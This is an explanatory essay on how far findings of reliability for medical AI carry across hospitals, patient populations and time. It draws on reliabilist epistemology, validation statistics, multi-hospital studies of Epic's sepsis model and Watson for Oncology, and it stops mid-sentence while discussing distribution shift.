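# Local reliability of AI systems: how far a finding of reliability carries to other hospitals, populations and periods

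## What does it mean to say that an AI system is reliable?

Calling an AI system reliable means judging that it gives correct or adequate outputs most of the time for a given task. Hospitals and regulators make such judgements about medical prediction systems, which take in a patient's records, blood tests or scans and produce a diagnosis or a probability, such as a 30% risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The evidence for a judgement comes from particular patients treated by particular staff in one place over a few years. People then apply the judgement more widely, as when a hospital in another country buys the system, or the hospital that first tested it is still using it five years later.

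Whether people are justified in applying a finding of reliability to another hospital, population or period depends partly on what "reliable" means. Philosophers have used the word to say when a person may believe the output of a process or machine. Statisticians and clinical researchers have more exact measures of how often a system errs and in which direction. Medicine is a good field for combining the two approaches because researchers have tested medical prediction systems in more places than most other kinds of AI.

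### Reliability as a ground for belief

The philosophical use owes most to Alvin Goldman. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) asked what makes some beliefs justified and others not. Earlier answers had looked at the belief itself, such as whether the believer was able to doubt it or whether it was self-evident. Goldman found counterexamples to each, and in many of them the belief met the proposed condition but had been formed in a bad way. In one, a man called Humperdink believes a long and complicated proposition that cannot be false so long as he believes it, but he believes it only because a fraudulent logic teacher has taught him a bogus rule. Nobody would call his belief justified.

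Goldman therefore looked at what causes beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it.

On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat thirty yards away is more justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpses one in the distance, because quick looks at distant things produce false beliefs more often. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman did not specify what share of the beliefs it produces must be true; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share must be greater than one half, and presumably a lot greater. The believer does not have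 to know that the process is reliable, so a woman who has forgotten where she learned a fact may still be justified in believing it.

A "process" here is a type of operation, since a single event can't be right, say, 80% of the time. The old difficulty of deciding how broadly to define the type is called the generality problem. It matters a good deal when the process is a program running in many hospitals.

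### From belief to computation

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has done most to apply this view to computers, beginning with simulations. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that affect whether its result is right. For most scientific computing the opacity is essential, meaning that no human being could know them all. There are too many steps, they run too fast, and even with a full record nobody could check each one in a lifetime. If believing a result required checking the steps, nobody would be justified in believing the results of a large simulation.

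Durán and Formanek drop the requirement. They replace the mental process in Goldman's formula with a computer simulation, so that researchers are justified in believing a result when a reliable simulation produced it. In an example also borrowed from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good, whereas a good espresso that a bad machine made by luck does not. They state in passing the condition for this inference, which is that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all things being equal. Few people would worry about this condition for a coffee machine that stays on the same counter, but it is a much greater concern for a program that moves between hospitals.

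Durán and Formanek think scientists should have to give reasons for thinking a process reliable, which Goldman does not require of a believer. Scientists already give such reasons in practice. In Durán and Formanek's view, anyone who relies on a procedure for checking software must be able to say why that procedure is any good. They name four sources of reliability. The first, verification and validation, checks that the code computes the intended model and that its results match measurements. The second, robustness analysis, checks whether differently built models agree, for instance by running two simulations of the same epidemic in Italy side by side. The third is the history of successful and failed implementations, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

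Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the view to medical AI. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even though none of them could retrace the calculation. This position, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output without needing to inspect its inner workings.

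A system's reliability gives doctors reason to believe its output but does not settle how they should act on it. Suppose a reliable system reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for the first symptoms, to spare the baby the side effects. Both are putting safety first, and Durán and Jongsma hold that the system's reliability cannot determine which choice is right.

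### Why opacity makes the view attractive

The main alternative is transparency, the idea that people should believe an output when they can see how the algorithm arrived at it. For a complicated model, this usually means running a second program that explains the first, for example by colouring the parts of a skin photograph that counted towards a diagnosis of melanoma. Durán and Jongsma object that the second program is also an algorithm, so the doctor still needs a reason to believe that its picture, however persuasive, shows what the first program did.

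This seems right about after-the-fact explanations, but it has less force against models simple enough for a person to read directly. Such models need no second program to explain them, and some researchers want to make them compulsory in medicine. Durán and Jongsma reply briefly that restricting medicine to these models might defeat the purpose of using AI at all. They still count transparency among the things that can contribute to a system's reliability.

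Medical practice offers a different kind of support. When trials have shown that a drug works, doctors prescribe it even if nobody fully understands its mechanism. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI is in much the same position. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) develop this comparison into their own form of reliabilism, which is distinct from Durán's but compatible with it. They use the methods that warrant confidence in a new drug as a pattern for testing algorithms.

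They also point out that opacity, which leads people to rely on a system's record, makes it harder to tell when that record will stop being a guide. Suppose a system has learned to recognise COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, and a few years later fewer patients have those symptoms. A hospital could anticipate the problem if it knew that the system relied on them, but with an opaque system it may not know.

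### The current definition, and what counts as evidence

In the most recent full statement of the account, in *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán uses "true" loosely, to mean adequate to the purpose at hand, and uses "system" to cover both the program and the practices by which people specify, code, use and maintain it.

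"Most of the time" can mean two things. On a frequency reading, reliability is the share of outputs that are actually correct. On a propensity reading, it is the share that would be correct across the cases that might arise, including those that never do. Suppose a system has read 1,000 scans at one clinic and got 930 right, and that it fails badly on children but by chance no child came in. Its reliability is 93% on the frequency reading, but lower on the propensity reading if children are among the cases that might arise.

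Durán prefers to treat reliability as a propensity, following William Alston, for whom a reliable method "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". He contrasts this with what he calls Goldman's frequentism, although in 1979 Goldman declined to choose between frequency and propensity, on the grounds that people ordinarily don't distinguish them. They assume that the frequency they have observed would roughly hold both in the long run and in realistic situations that never occur. Durán says the choice makes no difference to his chapter, but it matters to someone deciding whether to use a system in a new hospital. Unlike a frequency, which may be only a fact about one clinic's past, a propensity extends to patients nobody has yet tested, so someone has to say which range of cases is appropriate.

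Users cannot observe a machine's propensity directly, so they need evidence of it. Durán calls such evidence "reliability indicators", which are methods, measurements, practices or forms of expertise that suggest an algorithm is reliable. He sorts them into three types.

Technical performance covers how well the system is built and how well it runs. Researchers can test it through validation, for example by comparing an algorithm's prediction of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease.

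The second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns whether the system was built on sound concepts and knowledge of the field. Durán's main example is a system that fails on this count. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on some 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal, and reported impressive results. But what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not based on any research on crime. Durán concludes that the network's classification of a man as a criminal does not justify anyone in believing that he is one, however well the network sorts the photographs.

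Durán counts the debates in which a community accepts an algorithm's outputs, rejects them or restricts their use as part of the social construction of reliability. In one such debate, researchers using BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Others warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viral infections such as shingles, and the researchers who had proposed it accepted that the system's suggestion was valid only under certain conditions.

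No single indicator is decisive, and how much each one matters depends on the context. Durán admits that he has no rule for settling conflicts between them. Critics also object to the view on other grounds. Humphreys, for example, argues that a few egregious errors should count against a system however rare they are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) is about this objection.

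While discussing expert knowledge, Durán remarks that algorithms "might only be locally reliable". How people document, code, run and maintain a system may make it reliable in one context but not in another. Durán and Jongsma had already written that the conditions of reliability vary between institutions. Both works mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments that ran into difficulties outside the United States.

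Epistemologists already had a use for the term "local reliability". In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it means getting the truth in scenarios close to the one in question, as opposed to across all uses of a method. Durán's remark is about contexts of use, and for a medical system the relevant context is its setting, meaning the place, patients, equipment, record-keeping and clinical practice in which people use it. If the remark is correct, the question "is this system reliable?" is incomplete until somebody specifies where, for whom and when. How far a finding of reliability carries beyond its first setting mostly has to be measured.

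### How researchers measure it

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) connect the philosophical account to the measurements. They define reliability relative to a task, and their indicators include external validation, calibration and the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. These statistical terms have exact meanings, which a small example shows.

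In an invented example, a ward has 100 patients, 20 of whom develop sepsis. Two models sort the patients into the same four groups, but each group's predicted risk differs between the models.

| Patients in the group | Patients who develop sepsis | Risk according to model A | Risk according to model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 (5%) | 5% | 20% |
| 30 | 3 (10%) | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 40% | 70% |
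| 10 | 7 (70%) | 70% | 90% |

Suppose the ward wants an alert for any patient with a risk of 40% or more. Model A then raises alerts for the 30 patients in the bottom two rows, 15 of whom develop sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of patients who develop sepsis that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of patients who don't develop sepsis that it doesn't flag, is 65 out of 80, or 81%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 15 out of 30, or 50%.

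The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If model A kept the same sensitivity and specificity among 1,000 patients of whom only 40 develop sepsis, it would raise 30 correct alerts and 180 false ones, so one alert in seven would be correct.

All three figures change with the threshold. Researchers therefore often report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In this example, pairing each of the 20 patients who develop sepsis with each of the 80 who do not gives 1,600 pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 1,173 pairs, and the scores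 are equal in 274, each of which counts as half by convention. The AUROC is (1,173 + 137) ÷ 1,600, or about 0.82.

Model B puts the patients in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.82, but its predicted risks are badly wrong. Of the 30 patients to whom it gives a 40% risk, three develop sepsis. Its risks add up to 43 expected cases on a ward that has 20. Model B lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 people given a 20% risk have the outcome. Model A is well calibrated in every row. With the alert still set at 40%, model B flags 60 patients, twice as many as model A, and 70% of its alerts are false. It catches 18 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for model A, but a ward using model A could catch those three extra cases by lowering the threshold, and it would know what risk it was acting on.

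The same table shows why an AUROC is not a percentage of right answers. Models A and B have identical AUROCs, but at the 40% threshold A classifies 80 of the 100 patients correctly and B classifies 56. Durán misreads the AUROC of 0.954 for Wu and Zhang's network as meaning that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly. The error does not undermine his argument, which is that accuracy would not be enough, however high.

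These measures also suggest that "true most of the time" is an imperfect description of reliability. A program that never raised an alert on this ward would be right about 80 patients in 100 but would help none of them. And a predicted risk of 10% can be right or wrong only about a group, not about the one patient who receives it. Ferrario and colleagues instead describe outputs as "epistemically adequate", which for high-stakes uses includes a disciplined treatment of uncertainty and acceptable trade-offs between kinds of error. That description fits risk models better. It requires a reliability verdict to cover several properties, and a model may keep one of them in a new setting while losing another.

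### Internal, external and local validation

Each of these figures describes the patients on whom it was measured. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as the data used to build it, often from patients held back for testing. External validation tests the finished model on data from a setting or period not used to build it. Local validation tests the model on data from the setting where it is or will be used.

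A test can be external without being local. If a company builds a model on patients in Boston and tests it in Chicago, the Chicago test is an external validation. A hospital in Rotterdam that is thinking of buying the model has no local validation until it runs the model on its own patients.

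## How much does one system's performance differ between hospitals?

The more a system's results vary between hospitals, the more the hospital in Rotterdam would learn from running its own test of the model. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful case because hundreds of American hospitals have used it and several teams have tested it. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health record systems and offers the model to its customers. The model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

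### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built it on more than 400,000 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic told customers the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, it caught a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

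Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the researchers' choice of a low threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model was already missing two thirds of the sepsis patients and would have missed even more. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it is calculated across all thresholds.

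A more serious difficulty is that Epic and the Michigan team measured slightly different things. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the gap besides the change of hospital: version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, and Epic's definition of sepsis was not based on clinical criteria. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that counts those orders can score well without giving doctors any new information. A Michigan team later tested the model on the records of 77,000 adults, using only data from before any tests or treatment for sepsis. The model did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). The move to a new hospital may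 therefore explain only part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.63.

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) offers a cleaner comparison, because one team tested version 1 at nine hospitals in a single US network. Across more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely above chance, to 0.72. This gap of 0.18 between the best and worst hospitals is wider than the gap of 0.13 between the Michigan result and the bottom of Epic's range. Patel and colleagues, who obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers, list all nine under Oregon Health & Science University, but that is probably an author's employer rather than the network, since Wong and colleagues describe the university's data as coming from one large academic centre.

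The two lowest results came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters, and the two highest from hospitals where it was below 5%. But one hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, lower than three hospitals with somewhat higher rates. According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The model ranked patients hardly better than chance at the two hospitals with the lowest results, which accounted for 41% of the encounters.

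### Version 2 in four health systems

In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses a different statistical method. Each customer can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic centre that takes the more complicated cases. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals. The fourth system, MetroHealth in Cleveland, contributed a safety net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay.

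All four had tuned the model before switching it on. The researchers used the scores it produced in real time after that, excluding any that came after the onset of sepsis. They used the same definition of sepsis everywhere, which requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. For each system, they found the threshold that would catch 60% of the patients who developed sepsis and calculated the other measures at that threshold.

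| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

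These differences are too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.81 to 0.83 in Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth.

The health system where the model performs best depends on the measure. Its AUROC is highest at MetroHealth, but four in five alerts there are false because fewer than 2% of patients develop sepsis. In Oregon the AUROC is lower, but a larger share of alerts is correct because sepsis is more than three times as common as at MetroHealth. At Emory the model does well on both measures, but half of its correct alerts come less than two hours before onset.

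Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless the hospital has a blood count result. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded from these results patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count result. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to 54% at Emory and from 60% to 42% in Michigan.

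Wong and colleagues see this as one possible reason for the differences, since hospitals vary in how quickly they can run a blood count. They also suspect that the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that start in hospital, and that it performs worse on the more complicated patients at large academic centres.

Version 2 did better than version 1 in all four systems, on every measure and at every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and in its best system it ranked patients slightly better than version 2 did in its worst. The version a hospital has bought is therefore not enough to predict how well the model works there.

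The study's design may explain a little of version 2's advantage. Version 2 was sending the alerts while version 1 ran silently, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. But sepsis rates stayed level after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

### What happens when a hospital copies a threshold

The threshold that catches 60% of cases ranges from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 37 does not mean a 37% risk, and the same score may indicate different risks at different hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have received no alert for sepsis patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36, and so would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Staff would have noticed fewer alerts and might have taken that for an improvement. If Emory had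 copied Michigan's threshold, it would have caught more cases but had more false alarms. Neither hospital could have known how much its detected cases or false alarms would change without running the model on its own patients.

Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and expects hospitals to choose their own afterwards, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At that threshold, the model caught 62% of sepsis patients at Tufts Medicine, a group of three Boston-area hospitals that ran it without local tuning. In the four hospital systems that Wong and colleagues studied, it would have caught fewer than 60% in Michigan and more than 60% in the other three.

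The effect can be large, as with another Epic tool, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that both used a threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, the tool flagged 63% of those who died and 30% of those who did not. Among people aged 65 or over in the south-eastern United States, it flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who did not. A threshold can give different results even within one hospital. Two Michigan studies of version 1 of the sepsis model both used a threshold of 6 and found nearly identical AUROCs, but 12% of alerts were correct in one and 8% in the other.

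Every hospital can catch 60% of its sepsis cases by choosing its own threshold, but Michigan would then raise alerts for 17 in every 100 patients who never develop sepsis, compared with 4 in every 100 at MetroHealth. The model ranks patients less accurately in Michigan, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

### Differences that come from the way researchers measure

Results can also differ within the same hospitals when the definition of sepsis changes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals that had trained version 2 on its own patients. The model ran silently through 198,494 encounters in 2024, and the researchers compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition that the US Centers for Disease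 Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's rules for reporting hospital quality. This spread of 0.09, for the same model, hospitals and patients, is almost as wide as the 0.10 spread between the four health systems.

The choice of which scores to evaluate matters even more. A patient who stays for several days receives hundreds of scores, and most researchers judge the model by the highest one before the onset of sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues did this for 31,951 stays at Tufts and found an AUROC of 0.86. When they tested at each hour of the same stays whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and 4% of alerts were correct instead of 14.5%. The lower figures are probably closer to what a nurse responding to alerts would see.

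Version 1's great weakness was in detecting sepsis before doctors suspected it. When Wong and colleagues used only the scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test common in suspected sepsis), version 2's AUROC fell only slightly in each health system, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger fall, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only the scores from before the first lactate order.

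None of this undermines the comparison between the four systems, because Wong and colleagues used the same definition and method for all four. But a hospital that finds an AUROC of 0.86 when another has found 0.90 cannot conclude that the model works less well on its own patients unless both hospitals used the same definition and method.

### Other Epic tools

The sepsis model is not unusual. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, in which outside researchers had tested Epic's tools. They pooled the results for five of the tools. When a study covered several hospitals or patient groups, they counted each result separately.

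| What the tool predicts | Number of results | Lowest and highest AUROC | Pooled AUROC | AUROC according to Epic | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 15 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 97.2% |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 11 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 | 99.7% |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 93.6% |
| Approaching end of life | 3 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 96.9% |
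| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 98.6% |

The last column gives I², a measure of heterogeneity that estimates how much of the variation between results comes from real differences rather than chance. Values above 90% are very high. However, in studies with tens of thousands of patients, chance plays such a small part that even a modest real difference produces a high I². The I² values show that the differences are real, but the lowest and highest results show how large they are.

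Some of these differences are also between groups of patients rather than between hospitals. The lowest result for readmission came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics as outpatients, and the lowest for deterioration came from 500 patients with COVID-19. These groups are unusual, so their results are of limited use to a hospital that wants a tool for all its patients.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.80 for the deterioration tool, close to the pooled 0.79 that outside researchers found. But in one study of surgical patients at seven hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. A developer can therefore report an accurate average that still gives a hospital little idea of what to expect.

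The pooled figure for sepsis needs more caution. It describes only two organisations, since nine of the 11 results come from the network that Lyons and colleagues studied and the other two from Michigan. Its confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is for the average, and five of the 11 results lie outside it. Patel and colleagues themselves warn that a hospital cannot predict a tool's performance there from a pooled average, and they advise hospitals to run a tool silently on their own patients before letting it send alerts.

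### Watson for Oncology

Durán's example of local reliability is a different kind of system, Watson for Oncology, which IBM began selling in 2015. The program classed possible treatments for a patient's cancer as recommended, for consideration or not recommended. Durán writes that it gave accurate diagnoses and treatments in the United States, although Watson advised on treatment for patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. He adds that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best judgement.

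IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. According to Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, it was trained for more than four years using American treatment guidelines and clinical experience in the United States. By the end of 2015 it had also taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role* reports that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering instructed it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, rather than leaving it to work out its advice from this material. Its recommendations therefore largely reflected the practice of one New York hospital.

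Researchers elsewhere then compared Watson's advice with their own doctors' decisions. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) found 26 such studies, in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96%. The lowest rate came from a study of 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea and the highest from a study in China.

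Agreement rates vary at least as much by type of cancer as by country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports agreement on lung cancer of 91% in Thailand, 96% in India and 97% in China. For breast cancer, the rates were 76%, 93% and 79%, respectively. In one group of Thai patients, the rate was 95% for colon cancer and 63% for ovarian cancer. Zhou and colleagues, who pooled nine studies from India, China and South Korea, found the highest agreement for breast cancer and the lowest for stomach cancer.

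The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is defined. In most studies, researchers counted the doctors' choice as agreeing with Watson if Watson listed it as either "recommended" or "for consideration". Seven of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled gave full figures, covering 1,738 patients. Doctors chose a "recommended" treatment for 55% of these patients, a "for consideration" treatment for 29%, and one that Watson advised against for 10%. Watson did not cover the doctors' choice for the remaining 6%. Agreement is therefore 84% if both categories count and 55% if only recommended treatments do. The other two studies were of bowel cancer in South Korea, and the pooled totals imply that doctors there chose a recommended treatment for 47% of 725 patients.

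There is much less evidence for Denmark. Wu and colleagues found no study from there, and Durán gives no rate. The article he cites for the poor match in South Korea and Denmark is about patients' views of Watson.

### Does agreement with doctors show that Watson was accurate?

Agreement with local doctors would measure Watson's accuracy only if the doctors were always right, and doctors may differ from Watson for reasons that have little to do with medical error on either side. In China the main reason for disagreement was cost, and in Thailand it was often a difference in regional guidelines. If a hospital chooses a cheaper drug than the one Watson recommends because the patient cannot pay, the disagreement does not show that Watson was wrong about which drug works better.

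High agreement can also mislead, because Watson and the doctors may be following the same outdated guideline, or the doctors may have seen Watson's advice before deciding. In seven of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, the researchers either took no steps to prevent doctors from seeing the advice first or did not describe any. IBM also had a stake in some of the research. Its staff co-wrote *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study of treatment decisions in Thailand.

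Durán could reply that advice a hospital cannot follow is not "true" there, in his loose sense of the word, even if it would be good advice in New York. Low agreement would then count against Watson in hospitals that lack the recommended drugs, and Wu and colleagues report that agreement was generally lower in those hospitals. This seems a fair defence of half of the example, the claim that Watson suited some hospitals badly.

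The other half is that Watson was reliable in the United States, and the evidence for that is very thin. Only one of the 26 studies took place there. It covered 88 breast cancer patients and again compared Watson with clinicians. Even high agreement would have been weak evidence of reliability, because American specialists had trained Watson and it might have been repeating what they would have advised. A better test would have been whether patients did better when their doctors used Watson, or whether independent specialists preferred its choices when they didn't know which were Watson's. Durán acknowledges reports that many claims about Watson were exaggerated. He cites a report on internal IBM documents that described some of its recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect".

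So Watson is a poor example of a system that was reliable at home but not abroad, because the evidence that it was reliable anywhere is weak. The Epic Sepsis Model better supports Durán's claim that reliability can be local, since researchers compared its scores with patients' later outcomes and still found large differences between hospitals.

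## Why does a system that works in one hospital or population fail in another?

Researchers ran into this problem with the first diagnostic programs. In 1961 Homer Warner built the earliest probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on patients from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall then compared data from three places and concluded that a disease produced the same symptoms at different rates in each. A decade later Alvan Feinstein argued that diagnosis by probability could never work, because hospitals differ in how accurately staff observe patients, how common each disease is and even what the recorded terms mean. Ten years after that, Tim de Dombal cited large surveys that had found such differences, and doubted that a program built on one hospital's data could work in others.

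These explanations still apply to today's much larger models. A model receives only data from a hospital, so if it does worse in a new hospital, the data there must differ from the data used to build it. Any such difference is a distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a model is robust only to particular changes, within a certain range and to a certain tolerance. It therefore helps to consider the possible changes one at a time.

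### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for a patient's recorded inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution, P(X,Y), is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. There are two ways to split it:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that 1,000 people come to an emergency department, 300 of them have a fever, 100 have sepsis and 60 have both. The share with both, 6%, equals the share with a fever (30%) times the share of feverish patients who have sepsis (20%). It also equals the share with sepsis (10%) times the share of sepsis patients who have a fever (60%). Each of these shares can differ between hospitals, with different effects on a model whose predicted risks were right in its first hospital.

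| What differs in the new hospital | What stays the same | Predicted risks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, P(X) (covariate shift) | The risk for patients with given inputs | Stay right | Can rise or fall |
| How common the outcome is, P(Y) (label shift) | The inputs typical of patients with and without the outcome | Become wrong | Stays the same |
| The risk for patients with given inputs | Possibly the mix of inputs | Become wrong | Can rise or fall |

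If more patients have a fever, more will usually have sepsis too, so we can't tell from the raw numbers which kind of shift has occurred. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proposes using the direction of cause and effect to decide. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A specialist clinic may see older patients than a family doctor does, but one can hope that two people with the same age and cholesterol run the same risk in both places. A diagnostic model usually predicts a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack in progress from chest pain. A larger share of a heart clinic's patients are having heart attacks, but the attacks should cause much the same symptoms as anywhere else. On this account, moving to a new mix of patients should preserve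 a prognostic model's calibration but not its discrimination, and a diagnostic model's discrimination but not its calibration.

### When patients are more alike

A model's AUROC can fall even when all its predicted risks are right. Model A from the earlier example sorted 100 ward patients into groups with risks of 5%, 10%, 40% and 70%, and its AUROC was 0.82. Suppose an intensive care unit uses the same model on 100 patients, and each predicted risk is still right. No patients there have a 5% risk, 20 have a 10% risk, 70 have a 40% risk and 10 have a 70% risk. Of these patients, 37 develop sepsis and 63 do not, which gives 2,331 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 924 pairs, and the scores are equal in 1,233. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (924 + 616.5) ÷ 2,331, or 0.66.

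The model is no worse at estimating each patient's risk in intensive care than on the ward. On the ward, many of the comparisons were between a very sick patient and a fairly healthy one, who are easy to rank by risk. Most patients in intensive care have similar risks, so they are harder to rank.

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model in nine hospitals. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to the narrower range of risk among sicker patients. That probably explains much of it, but perhaps not all, since the model was also poorly calibrated.

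The choice of which visits to count also affects the result. In about two thirds of the visits in the study, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that tested the model only on admitted patients could easily conclude that it worked worse there than at Dutta and colleagues' hospitals, even if it worked equally well.

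Correct predictions in one place guarantee correct predictions in another only if the first place had patients like those in the second. A model built on data from adults may be right about every adult and still have no basis for its predictions about children.

### When the disease is rarer

Suppose a diagnostic model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Among 1,000 patients in a clinic where 10% have the disease, the model flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not, so its positive predictive value is 80 ÷ 170, or 47%. Among 1,000 patients in a clinic where 2% have the disease, it flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not, so its positive predictive value is 16 ÷ 114, or 14%.

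The general formula is

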